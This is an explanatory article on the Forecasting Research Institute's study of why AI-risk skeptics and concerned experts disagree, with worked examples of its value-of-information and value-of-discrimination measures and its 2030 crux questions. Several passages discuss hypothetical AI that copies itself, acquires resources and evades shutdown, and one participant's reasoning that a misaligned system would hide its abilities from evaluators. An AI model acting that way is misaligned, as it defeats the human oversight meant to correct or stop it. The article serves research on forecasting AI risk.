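FRI picked people because they disagreed, and the skeptics it picked were especially hard to persuade. They had already been through four months of debate in 2022 and still gave less than 1%. Anyone those debates had persuaded to go above 1% would not have qualified. The study therefore can't show how a typical superforecaster, or a typical member of the public, would react to 80 hours of argument about AI. It also can't measure the effect of the discussion precisely, because it had only 11 people on each side and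 no comparison group that followed the news without joining the discussion.

The selection matters less to whether misunderstanding caused the gap. If the skeptics had doubted the danger only because they hadn't met the arguments for it, two months of reading those arguments, questioning specialists and debating advocates should have moved at least several of them a long way. But the largest increase in any skeptic's estimate was 0.7 percentage points, and the largest change in either direction was a drop from 3% to 2%.

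The skeptics also spent more than twice as long on the project as the concerned group, and much of the extra time went into studying the other side's case. The study is therefore a fairly demanding test of Alexander's suspicion that the superforecasters hadn't digested the arguments, but a much weaker test of the opposite suspicion, that the experts had never properly faced a good skeptic. The concerned group got no comparable reading list, and its median member spent about four hours a week on the project, including the calls, the forum and the forecasts. The concerned group's forecasts might have fallen further if FRI had made the group study the skeptics' case as hard.

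A person can also summarize an argument without grasping why anyone finds it convincing. Rosenberg and colleagues concede that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach. A call between Blake and Wesley, a concerned participant, shows what it might involve.

Wesley compared the situation to a car whose accelerator is stuck and whose engine keeps getting more powerful. The driver is still steering and hasn't crashed yet. Wesley couldn't say exactly how the driver would die, but was fairly sure it would happen unless someone fixed the engine. Blake accepted the comparison up to a point and wouldn't have been surprised by a crash. But Blake said that forecasting extinction by 2100 was like predicting a crash between mile marker 1 and mile marker 1.1.

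Wesley then tried to find out why Blake's estimate was so low, asking whether Blake thought that AI far more capable than humans wouldn't arrive this century, or that it would arrive and do no great harm. Blake didn't rule out either. Blake also thought that present safeguards looked insufficient and didn't know whether better ones would come in time. Wesley agreed with much of this but couldn't see how it led to an estimate of one in a thousand. Near the end, the moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for many outcomes that nobody had thought of. Wesley asked why humans would end up fine in nearly all of them.

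By then each of them could have passed FRI's test. Wesley knew what Blake believed but didn't see how those beliefs led to the forecast. Some people would call that a failure of understanding, and others a disagreement about how to reason from the same facts, which is the kind of difference the worldview reading describes. More hours might have helped, but after an hour of careful questions Wesley said that forecasts could not resolve most of the disagreement.

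In other exchanges, the two sides understood each other. Flint, a skeptic, thought extinction very unlikely because an AI would have to put maximum, persistent effort into wiping out humanity. Pascal, from the concerned group, asked whether it would matter if an AI could do this with less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint said it would, and Pascal said that evidence that it would remain difficult would change his own view too. They agreed on what they would need to know, but no one is likely to observe it by 2030.

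A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) summary drew a harsher lesson from the skeptics' failure to change their estimates. The reader argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that can't bring smart people with good forecasting records anywhere near its conclusion is probably wrong too. The reader would have thought differently if the superforecasters had gone up to 1% or 2%. But failure to persuade counts against both sides here. The skeptics' arguments were shorter, and several people in the concerned group also had good forecasting records, yet that group barely changed its estimates. The reader's answer was that people who work on AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history. That may be true, but FRI's data can't test a claim about motives.

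### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern among other experts?

By the end of FRI's study, the skeptics knew the arguments, but many AI researchers don't. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or publications in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

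Less familiar respondents tended to be less concerned. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that some skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises.

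That is only weak evidence against FRI's result. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% (0.23 squared) of the variation in people's answers. It is also unclear which causes which, since people who worry about AI have a reason to read about AI safety. The ten or so safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms best and worry most, may account for much of the correlation. About 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and those already interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply.

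Field's survey also included a small experiment. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read a short passage and rated the statements again. Some read a warning by a well-known expert or a vivid scenario of the near future, while others read a news article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Answers shifted slightly toward concern, but too little to establish that the readings had any effect. The alarming passages shifted answers about as much as the news article did. Field takes the small shift as a sign of two settled worldviews, one of AI as a controllable tool and the other of AI as an uncontrollable agent.

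Reading a passage for under five minutes can't make someone familiar with a field, so the experiment alone is weak evidence of what real familiarity would do. FRI's skeptics provide much better evidence. Few people without a professional interest in AI risk have spent as long on the case for it, and the skeptics' median rose by 0.02 percentage points. The two studies are compatible if unfamiliarity keeps some researchers from ever considering the danger, while people who do consider it can still judge it to be very small. Field's respondents might become more worried if they spent 80 hours on the subject, since they weren't chosen for having already resisted the arguments, but neither study tested this.

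## How can one measure how much a question would change a mind?

Almost nobody changed their views much during eight weeks of argument, so if the skeptics and the concerned group were going to converge, it would have to be because of events. To identify which events might bring them closer, FRI needed a score for ranking possible cruxes.

Hickman, one of Rosenberg's co-authors, explains the two measures FRI settled on. The value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects learning the answer to a crux to improve their forecast of the ultimate question. The value of discrimination (VOD) is how much closer two people expect that answer to bring their forecasts.

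### One person's expected update

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate value of information (VOI) with an invented forecaster, Alice, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if that happens, she would raise her forecast to 28%.

These three numbers determine Alice's forecast if the event doesn't happen. Her two conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average to 20%, so the missing one has to be (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%. In the study, FRI asked participants for their forecast if the crux happened and calculated the other one this way. *CruxBench* (2026), which scores cruxes written by AI models, uses the same rule. The same rule can be used to spot impossible answers. Someone whose overall forecast is 1% can't expect to raise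 it to 20% after an event with a 10% chance, because that possibility alone would contribute 2 percentage points to the overall forecast.

The simplest measure, Alice's average change, is useless because her possible changes cancel out. She has a 35% chance of going up by 8 points and a 65% chance of going down by 4.3. A useful score has to count movement in either direction as a gain.

FRI built its score on the logarithmic scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what actually happened. Scores are never above zero, and higher is better. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows how heavily the rule penalizes overconfidence. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 99% scores −0.01 if the event happens and −4.6 if it doesn't. Raising the forecast to 99.9% improves the first score by only 0.009 but lowers the second to −6.9. FRI's published values match base-10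 logarithms, which change only the unit, so −4.6 and −6.9 would become −2 and −3.

Now suppose Alice has moved to 28% and that 28% is the right probability. If she had stuck with 20%, how much worse would she have scored on average? With probability 28% the catastrophe happens, and the new forecast beats the old by log(0.28/0.20). With probability 72% it doesn't happen, and the new forecast does slightly worse, by log(0.72/0.80). The average is

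0.28 × log(0.28/0.20) + 0.72 × log(0.72/0.80) = 0.0409 − 0.0329 = 0.0080.

Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new forecast from the old. It is zero if the forecast doesn't change and positive if it moves in either direction. For the fall from 20% to 15.7% it is 0.0027. VOI is the average of the two divergences, with each weighted by how likely Alice thinks that answer is:

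0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045.

In general, let *u* be the original forecast, *c* the probability of the crux, *u*₁ the forecast if it happens and *u*₀ the forecast if it doesn't. Then

VOI = *c* × D(*u*₁, *u*) + (1 − *c*) × D(*u*₀, *u*), where D(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

Information theorists call this quantity the mutual information between the crux and the ultimate question. *Conditional Forecasting As Model Parameterization*, which builds on FRI's work, suggests probing for it between pairs of questions to help experts work out their own views.

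### Percent of maximum

On its own, 0.0045 means little. FRI therefore compares it with the score of a perfect question, one whose answer would tell Alice for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. She expects a 20% chance of moving to 100% and an 80% chance of moving to 0%, so the perfect question is worth

0.20 × log(1/0.20) + 0.80 × log(1/0.80) = 0.217.

The entropy of her forecast, a standard measure of how uncertain she is, is 0.217. Her crux captures 0.0045 of that, or 2.08%. FRI calls this share the percent of maximum.

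The maximum VOI depends on a person's starting forecast. It is about 0.24 for someone at 25%, but only 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%, who is already nearly sure of the answer. Comparing the raw VOI of a typical concerned participant with that of a typical skeptic would therefore mostly reflect the difference in their starting forecasts. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), an FRI study of how to write informative questions, also found raw VOI hard to interpret. It describes the percent of maximum as the fraction of a person's uncertainty that the crux is expected to remove.

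That description is right on average but can fail for a single answer. If Alice's event happens, she becomes less sure, because 28% is closer to an even chance than 20% is, and her entropy rises from 0.217 to 0.258. If the event doesn't happen, her entropy falls to 0.189. The weighted average of these two entropies is 0.213, and the VOI is the drop from 0.217 to that average.

The table gives a sense of the scale. The second and third rows are Rosenberg and colleagues' illustrations of unusually good cruxes. The last two rows are for Blake, the skeptic from the call with Wesley, and Yael, a concerned participant. Their crux is whether evaluators will conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown.

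| Forecaster | Original forecast | Chance of the crux | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if not | VOI | Percent of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (invented) | 20% | 35% | 28% | 15.7% | 0.0045 | 2.08% |
| Concerned forecaster (invented) | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% | 0.013 | 5.2% |
| Skeptic (invented) | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% | 0.0023 | 9.5% |
| Yael | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% | 0.0032 | 1.35% |
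| Blake | 0.20% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% | 0.00000075 | 0.01% |

These percentages look low because they compare a crux with an oracle, and no event in 2030 is likely to come close to that standard. The concerned forecaster in the second row has a one-in-five chance of dropping from 25% to about 6%, which most people would call a major change of mind, yet the crux scores only about 5%.

### Why FRI chose logarithms

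FRI considered several ways of measuring a change in belief. Many participants were revising very small probabilities, and Rosenberg and colleagues think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The first move doubles the estimated risk, while the second raises it by a fifth. But the second is 30 times as large when measured by subtraction, and 900 times as large when measured by squared differences, which the Brier score uses.

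Logarithms reduce this imbalance but don't reverse it. The divergence is 0.00017 for the move from 0.1% to 0.2% and 0.0015, nearly nine times as much, for the move from 15% to 18%. The small move comes out ahead only after dividing by the maximum, at 4.9% of the maximum for someone starting at 0.1%, against 0.8% for someone starting at 15%. So FRI's reason for using logarithms supports the percent of maximum, not raw VOI, and a ranking of questions can depend on which of the two it uses.

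### How far apart are two people?

VOD applies the same tool to a disagreement. FRI asks how much one person would gain, in expected logarithmic score, by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. It then asks the same question in reverse and adds the two answers, because nobody knows who is right. The sum simplifies to the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by the difference between the logarithms of their odds. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.)

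The formula matches an example in the appendix by Rosenberg and colleagues, in which two people put the chance of AI doom at 60% and 1%. Their odds are 1.5 and about 0.0101, and the base-10 logarithms of those odds differ by 2.17. Multiplying 2.17 by 0.59 gives 1.28, the distance printed in the appendix.

The VOD of a crux is the distance between two people now, minus the distance they can expect once they know the answer. Calculating the expected distance requires one probability for the crux, but the two people usually have different ones, so FRI takes the geometric mean of their odds (the square root of the product). In the appendix example, the crux is whether artificial general intelligence arrives, which one person thinks is 99% likely and the other 1%. The combined probability is 50%. If it arrives, both will say 60% and the distance will be zero. If it doesn't, the distance will be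 about 1.5. The expected distance is therefore about 0.77 and the VOD about 0.52, or 40% of the original distance. That share is the VOD's percent of maximum, since a perfect question would reduce the distance to zero.

FRI averages odds so that the combined probabilities that an event will and won't happen always add up to one. A geometric mean of the probabilities themselves doesn't guarantee this. For Blake and Yael, it would give a 21.7% chance that their crux happens and a 76.3% chance that it doesn't, for a total of only 98%.

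### Blake and Yael

FRI calculated the VOD of each crux for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, and used the median as the result for the groups. For the crux about dangerous capabilities, Blake and Yael are the median pair by percent of maximum. The figure of about 5% in Rosenberg and colleagues' abstract comes from this pair.

Blake's odds on the crux are 0.15/0.85 and Yael's are 0.315/0.685, so the combined probability is 22.17%.

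| | Blake | Yael | Gap (percentage points) | Logarithmic distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If the crux happens | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |
| Expected, at 22.17% | | | 21.7 | 0.466 |

The logarithmic distance falls from 0.493 to 0.466, and the difference, 0.026, is 5.35% of the original distance.

Rosenberg and colleagues state that the two will disagree by 21.48 percentage points in expectation instead of 22.7, a reduction of 1.22 points. The Forecasting Research Institute repeats these figures in its summary of the study, but they are slightly wrong. The weighted average of 30.3 and 19.2 is about 21.7, so the expected reduction is about 1.0 point, or 4.6% of the gap. The printed number comes from taking 5.35% off 22.7, which treats a share of a logarithmic distance as a share of a gap in percentage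 points. The mistake is small and doesn't affect the study's conclusion, but the two scales can differ by much more. In the appendix example, the expected gap in points falls by about half, while the logarithmic distance falls by 40%.

The combined probability matters more. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as today, and the logarithmic distance grows slightly. If Blake's 15% is right, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points and the logarithmic distance shrinks by almost 10%. Blake therefore expects the crux to narrow the disagreement, mainly because Blake thinks the dangerous capabilities probably won't appear and Yael's estimate will then fall. Yael expects no narrowing. The 5.35% is a compromise between these two views that neither participant holds.

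FRI also combined one side's probability for the crux with the other side's updates to calculate how much each side expects the other to learn. Yael thinks the crux is twice as likely as Blake does, so Yael expects Blake to learn nearly twice as much from it as Blake expects to. Rosenberg and colleagues note that when these expectations differ widely, the two sides have reason to bet.

### Convergent and divergent cruxes

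FRI calls a question a convergent crux if the two people can expect to disagree less after learning the answer (a positive VOD), and a divergent crux if they can expect to disagree more (a negative VOD).

A convergent crux can move both sides in the same direction, though people often picture it drawing them toward the middle. Blake and Yael would both move up if the crux happens and down if it doesn't, but Yael would move much further. Their expected gap shrinks because, on the combined probability, the crux is more likely not to happen, which would bring Yael down.

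This is an instance of the general rule that if two people agree on how likely an event is, it can't be a convergent crux for them. The forecasts each person would make after learning whether the event happened, weighted by its probability, average to their current forecast. If they agree on that probability, the average difference between their forecasts equals the current difference. On the logarithmic scale, the average distance can only stay the same or grow, because the measure is curved. VOD can therefore be positive only if two people disagree about how likely the crux is.

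If Mara and Jonas, the invented forecasters who put the risk at about 20% and 2%, disagree only about whether the self-improving AI system will exist by 2030, the VOD is 100% of the maximum. If they agree about that but disagree about the risk whether or not the system exists by then, the VOD is about −3%.

In that second case, the question is still informative to each of them, with a VOI of 6.5% of the maximum for Mara and 2.7% for Jonas, both higher than for Alice's crux. They would learn a good deal in 2030 but still disagree as much as before. This is why FRI needed both measures. VOI identifies the questions that would change someone's mind, while VOD bears more directly on the short-run form of the parameter reading, because it can be positive only when people expect different things to happen.

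Two people can diverge much more when they read the same event in opposite ways. Suppose one forecaster is at 20% and another at 5%, and both give an event an even chance. If it happens, the first goes up to 30% because they think the danger has become real, and the second goes down to 2% because they expect people to take precautions. If it doesn't, they go to 10% and 8%. The gap becomes either 28 points or 2, so its average is still 15. But the expected logarithmic distance is 83% larger than the current distance, because this measure gives extra weight to the case where they end up far apart.

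## Which short-term questions would have moved the forecasters, and by how much?

Among the questions FRI tested that resolve by 2030, the best would close about 5% of the gap between the median pair of opponents. No question on any other subject would close as much as 3%, and the question with the largest effect would widen the gap by 10%.

### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

Participants and FRI's staff produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, many of them in video calls and forum threads on topics such as robotics and policy. FRI also considered suggestions from the AI experts in its Conditional Trees study. Every two weeks, staff picked about 11 of the most promising ideas, quickly turned them into questions with rules for resolving them, and asked participants to spend about ten minutes on each. This produced 33 "flash" questions.

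FRI asked four more questions in a stricter form, and participants spent about an hour on each and wrote out their reasons. Three were new versions of flash questions, about whether evaluators would find certain dangerous abilities in AI models, whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size, and whether the US government would adopt at least five of 12 AI policies that Muehlhauser had suggested in 2023. The fourth was about world economic growth up to 2070, so its answer may come decades too late to serve as an early sign.

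All 22 participants answered the one-hour question about evaluators, but only five to eight concerned participants and seven to 11 skeptics answered each flash question. The table gives medians from Rosenberg and colleagues for nine of the 37 questions, with the skeptics' figure first in each pair. The last column gives the median pair's VOD as a percentage of the maximum. The forecasts date from spring 2023, and events have since made some of FRI's questions outdated.

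| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% / 25% | 1% / 25% | 0.10% / 22.78% | 5.35% |
| Two superpowers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% / 11.5% | 0.20% / 40% | 0.12% / 18.89% | 2.11% |
| The computing needed for a top AI result falls 100-fold within a month | 2% / 15% | 0.30% / 32% | 0.10% / 23.06% | 1.43% |
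| The median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 5% / 30% | 1% / 28% | 0.02% / 16.67% | 0.57% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% / 25% | 0.10% / 25% | 0.10% / 25% | 0.09% |
| The US requires testing of AI systems before release | 10% / 80% | 0.10% / 21% | 0.10% / 21% | −0.03% |
| AI causes two disasters of increasing size | 0.25% / 5% | 1.30% / 17% | 0.10% / 23.38% | −0.89% |
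| Experts accept a theoretical solution to AI alignment | 5% / 5% | 0.10% / 2% | 0.10% / 23.82% | −1.95% |
| Leading alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% / 20% | 0.10% / 6% | 0.10% / 32.39% | −10.33% |

The medians in a row can come from different people, so they don't have to average out to anyone's overall forecast.

### The METR question

METR, which was still called ARC Evals in 2023, tests whether leading AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. The question resolves yes if METR or a similar project concludes by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help, acquire the resources they need, and avoid deactivation when running outside a controlled environment. Evaluators can reach this conclusion from realistic tests, so the question can resolve yes without an AI escaping.

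The concerned group's median probability that the evaluators would find the three abilities was 25%, with individual forecasts from 3% to 60%. The skeptics' median was 1%, and eight of the 11 gave 4% or less. The two sides would still disagree about extinction if they knew the answer, which is evidence against the parameter reading's suggestion that this difference explains their disagreement. If the evaluators find the three abilities, the skeptics' median extinction risk is 1% and the concerned group's is 25%, a gap of 24 points. If they don't, the medians are 0.10% and 22.78%, a gap of almost 23 points.

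If the median skeptic accepted the concerned group's 25% chance of the event and changed nothing else, their risk estimate would rise to 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.10%, or about 0.3%. If the median concerned participant instead accepted the skeptics' 1% chance of the event, their estimate would be about 22.8%. In either case, the two would agree about what METR is likely to find but still be more than 20 percentage points apart on the risk, so most of their disagreement is about something else.

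The small convergence that FRI expects comes mostly from the event not happening. If it did happen, the skeptics' median would rise tenfold, but by less than one percentage point, and they consider the event very unlikely. If it didn't, which both sides think is likelier, the concerned group's median would fall by about two points. Combining the two groups' median forecasts of the event, 1% and 25%, with FRI's averaging method gives a chance of about 5.5%, so the case in which evaluators find nothing gets more than 94% of the weight. The concerned participants would take several more years of AI progress without these abilities as modest evidence that they had been too worried.

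Some pairs would converge much more. Riley, a concerned participant, thought the event 55% likely and would raise an estimate of long-run AI risk from 30% to 35% if it happened, or lower it to 23.9% if it didn't. Flint, a skeptic, thought the event 1% likely and would barely move from a risk estimate of 1.1% either way. Learning the answer would remove 23% of their disagreement in expectation, almost entirely by lowering Riley's estimate, but the likeliest result would still leave them about 23 points apart.

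Rosenberg and colleagues also worked out the best convergent crux for each of the 121 pairs of opponents. For 49 pairs, it was the ten-minute or one-hour version of the METR question. The next most common, whether an AI will write and deploy better AI-writing software without being asked, was best for only seven. So the METR question's lead doesn't depend on choosing Blake and Yael as the median pair.

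#### What would a positive finding mean?

The concerned group's median risk is 25% if the event happens, the same as at the start of the project. Individual forecasts would still move a lot, with eight of the 11 concerned participants becoming more worried and three less worried.

Xander would add ten points because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Ume would drop from 60% to 3%, reasoning that no sensible person would give a powerful system the chance to show these abilities in an open environment. If someone did, a misaligned system would have to be clever enough to evade shutdown but foolish enough to reveal itself before it could win. Ume therefore thought a positive result would most likely come from an aligned system harmlessly demonstrating its abilities. Zoe would also be a little less worried, because a finding by 2030 would show that people were evaluating AI well.

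Nine of the skeptics would be more worried, two wouldn't change their forecasts, and none would be less worried. Kim would go from 0.02% to 5%, fearing a self-copying "AGI virus" that nobody could detect or hunt down. Gus would go from 0.5% to 5%, because the finding would suggest that people were building networks that are hard to control. These two cases are good evidence that a demonstration can persuade people whom months of argument did not. But Kim gave the event a 0.1% chance and Gus 3.5%, so neither expected to raise their forecast.

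James was the only skeptic to say that these abilities probably wouldn't be dangerous. He argued that an AI might have them only in a weak form, that the question doesn't require it to harm anyone, and that people would respond to the finding by strengthening their safeguards.

Participants also disagreed about how hard the test was. Zoe and Stella, who were both concerned about AI risk, gave the event a low probability because evading shutdown seemed much harder than self-copying or acquiring resources. Zoe pointed out that copies running on rented cloud computers leave logs that investigators can trace. Some skeptics gave it a fairly high probability because they thought an evaluator could declare the criteria met in an underwhelming way. Eve thought safety organizations had strong incentives to do so. Blake, who gave it 15%, would have gone "far, far lower" if the question had been about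 an AI doing these things unprompted in the real world.

Blake's forecast therefore reflects how evaluators will apply a definition more than how dangerous AI will be in 2030. This may be why a positive result would raise Blake's risk estimate only from 0.20% to 0.22%. A stricter question might have moved Blake further, but Blake would also have thought a positive result less likely, so the expected change could have been larger or smaller.

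The concerned group expected the skeptics to learn much more from this question than the skeptics themselves did. The skeptics' median VOI is about 120 times as large when it is calculated from the skeptics' updates and the concerned group's probabilities for the event, instead of the skeptics' own probabilities. That raises the METR question from eighth to second in the skeptics' ranking by VOI. If AI were on course to show these abilities by 2030, the skeptics would be surprised, but their median risk forecast would rise only to 1%.

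### Questions that were worth nothing

Six questions had a VOI of zero for the median person on both sides. They asked whether

- US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030,
- the US government would require testing of AI systems before their release,
- AI alone would write five review articles in reasonably prominent journals and five apps that reach Apple's top ten,
- researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples, in different domains, of AI models showing instrumental convergence,
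- at least 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists, anthropologists and complexity researchers would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents seek self-preservation and resources, and
- one US political party's supporters would be at least twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority.

The question about mandatory testing shows most clearly that people can disagree strongly about the near future of AI without that causing their disagreement about its long-run danger. The concerned group's median probability of mandatory testing was 80% and the skeptics' was 10%, the widest gap between the groups on any of the 37 questions. Both groups will know the answer by 2030, but the median person in each expects to learn nothing from it about the risk of extinction.

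The result on economic growth is more surprising, because growth often comes up in debates about how fast AI will transform the world. More than half of each group saw no connection between 4% growth and AI risk. Some noted that the US had grown that fast in the late 1990s without advanced AI. One participant thought that large gains from AI could be good news, because they would show that people could control AI well enough to use it, or bad news, because they would show that AI was powerful. A forecaster who gives these two readings equal weight won't change their estimate.

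The zeros on instrumental convergence probably have more to do with the question's wording. Both sides thought the idea was important, and the METR question, which tests for closely related behavior, was among their better cruxes. But Ume thought published examples would be easy to produce, and Gus had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have one. Wesley, another concerned participant, complained that everything depended on who decided what counted as a demonstration, and called the resulting forecast "essentially meaningless".

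The median skeptic expected to learn nothing from 17 of the 37 questions, compared with seven for the median concerned participant, though others in each group may have expected to learn something from those questions. The skeptics' 17 include several well-known AI milestones, such as writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, forecasting better than a team of superforecasters, assembling a detailed model car from instructions, and solving one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

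The skeptics thought some of these milestones were more likely than the concerned group did. They gave the coding milestone a 70% chance by 2030, against the concerned group's 65%, and the mathematical one 20%, against 10%. This fits the 2022 tournament, where people with very different fears about 2100 had similar expectations for the next few years. But the skeptics didn't think an AI that could do these things was much more likely to kill everyone.

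### Red flags and green flags

FRI also looked at how much each event would change a person's estimate of the risk, regardless of how likely the event was. It listed red flags, which would sharply raise the estimate, and green flags, which would sharply lower it.

The skeptics' biggest red flag was a pair of disasters caused by AI. The first would kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days. The second, no more than three years later, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $10 billion of damage. A disaster would count only if a panel agreed that it wouldn't have happened without AI developed after 2022. A terrorist attack with a weapon that only advanced AI made possible would qualify, but drone strikes in Ukraine would not, since similar violence could have happened anyway.

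If both disasters happened, the median skeptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that the skeptics would have been wrong both about whether AI would do great harm so early and about whether society would respond well to the first warning. The other red flags included the METR finding and an AI deciding or heavily influencing a democratic election on its own initiative. After such an election, the median skeptic's forecast would be 1% according to the study's tables, but 1.5% according to its text.

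No event on FRI's list would raise the median skeptic's forecast above about 1.5%, which is below the lowest final forecast in the concerned group, 2.4%. FRI asked about each event separately, so the skeptics' forecasts might rise further if several happened together.

For the concerned group, the clearest red flag was a declared war lasting at least a year between two of the US, China, the EU and Russia. It would raise their median to 40%, presumably because governments at war would take more risks with AI. The pair of disasters was a red flag at first, with a median of 37% in the ten-minute forecasts. When FRI asked again and gave participants an hour, the median was 17%, which made it a green flag. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The median is not much use here, because some people might expect the disasters to frighten governments into action, while others would see them as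 the start of a larger catastrophe.

The skeptics' green flags were events that would slow AI down. Many skeptics expected AI to become very powerful eventually but not dangerous by 2100, so a delay would make them more confident that the danger would come later. If corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level or less, their median would halve to 0.05%. An enforced international pause of at least six months would lower it only to 0.09%, and would lower the concerned group's median to 9%.

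The concerned group's strongest green flag was a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. It would lower their median to 2%. Experts chosen by the concerned side would have to judge that most people who had thought carefully about the solution agreed it should work. Another green flag was a language model that never describes violence, whatever the input, and still performs well on other tasks. The question also required strong theoretical reasons to believe that the model would never fail, which Ume thought would take a very advanced understanding of what happens inside such models.

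Both groups' medians gave the alignment solution only a 5% chance, and the median skeptic's risk estimate would be 0.10% whether or not it happened. As in the second case of Mara and Jonas, the invented forecasters, the groups agree about the event but disagree about the risk. The solution is also the only event on the list that would bring the groups' median risk estimates within two percentage points of each other, because the concerned group's estimate would fall almost to zero.

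### Each side would follow its own authorities

For each group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk from AI at 5% or more when surveyed again in 2030, which had a median VOI of 1.15% of the maximum. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say that their estimate of the risk had halved, which had a median VOI of 2.43% of the maximum.

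Neither group would have changed its forecasts nearly as much if the other's authorities had changed their minds. The question about superforecasters changing their minds scored 0.43% of the maximum for the concerned group, and the one about alignment researchers scored zero for the median skeptic. Of the nine skeptics who answered the question about the researchers, seven wouldn't have changed their forecasts at all. Gus explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so if they couldn't persuade Gus now, their later change of mind might not matter either, depending on their reasons.

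Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably reasoned that if people whose reasoning they trust had changed their minds by 2030, something must have happened that would convince them too, and did not mean to copy their peers. On this interpretation, such a question summarizes many possible discoveries, so it is informative but doesn't help anyone work out what to watch for. The superforecaster question is also partly about the skeptics themselves, since nine of the 11 were superforecasters from that tournament.

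The remaining questions near the top of each list had little in common. The skeptics' second choice was whether 20 top superforecasters would think it at least 90% likely that a technology capable of killing everyone would exist by 2100. This fits their argument that extinction is hard to bring about, though it again relies on superforecasters' opinions. Their other top questions were whether AI would swing an election, whether developers would have to shut down an expensive AI system after it sought power, and whether an international body that included both the US and China and understood the danger would oversee AI safety. The concerned group's other top questions were about a war between major powers, the METR finding and the alignment solution.

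These lists rank questions by raw VOI. The METR question is not on the skeptics' list, but it ranks second for them by percent of maximum, at 0.90%, so it was more important to them than the list suggests.

FRI tested how much the rankings depended on chance by repeatedly drawing samples of 11 people from each group, allowing repeats, and ranking the questions again each time. The question about alignment researchers stayed near the top of the concerned group's list in almost every sample. The superforecaster question ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the skeptics' samples. Much of the order below these top questions was due to chance.

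The most informative question can also differ from person to person, which group medians don't show. FRI therefore found the best single question for each participant. It was worth 5.29% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and 9.53% for the median skeptic. The averages were higher, at 11.0% and 16.5%, because a few people had much more informative questions. Using each participant's own best question instead of the group's about doubles the value for the concerned group and multiplies it by eight for the skeptics, which suggests that the skeptics differed more in what would change their minds. These figures are probably a little too high, because picking the largest of some 30 rough guesses tends to select overestimates as well as good questions.

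Rosenberg and colleagues write at one point that any specific near-term crux could explain about 5–10% of the disagreement between the groups. That range appears to come from these individual figures, which measure VOI, not convergence. The highest convergence figure is the METR question's 5%, and most others are close to zero or negative.

### The question that would push the two sides apart

Whether alignment researchers would change their minds was the concerned group's most informative question and the strongest divergent crux. In the median pair, Riley put the risk at 30% and Claire, a skeptic, put it at 0.0000001%. Riley thought there was a 20% chance that the researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, Riley would drop to 15%, and if they didn't, Riley would rise to 33.8%. Claire gave a halving a 1% chance and wouldn't change her forecast in either case.

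If the researchers did become less worried, the gap between Riley and Claire would halve. But the two forecasts combine to a chance of about 5%, so the researchers will probably stay worried, and Riley will then be further from Claire than before. The expected gap grows from 30 points to about 32.9. (The published figure of 33.1 repeats the slip in the calculation for Blake and Yael.)

Riley doesn't expect to move away from Claire, because at Riley's own 20%, the average gap after the answer is exactly 30 points, the same as now. The average gap widens only if Claire is closer to the truth about what the researchers will do. In that case, Riley's current forecast allows for good news that Claire doesn't expect, and Riley will become more worried when it doesn't arrive.

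The flash question about US policy asked whether the government would implement at least four of Muehlhauser's 12 ideas. Every concerned participant who answered would be less worried if it did. The concerned group thought this was 65% likely, and the skeptics thought it was 15% likely. If the skeptics were right, the concerned group would become more worried, and the median pair's disagreement would grow by 7%. In the one-hour version, which required five of the 12 ideas, the concerned group's median chance was 36% and the skeptics' was 50%, and the expected change in the disagreement was almost zero.

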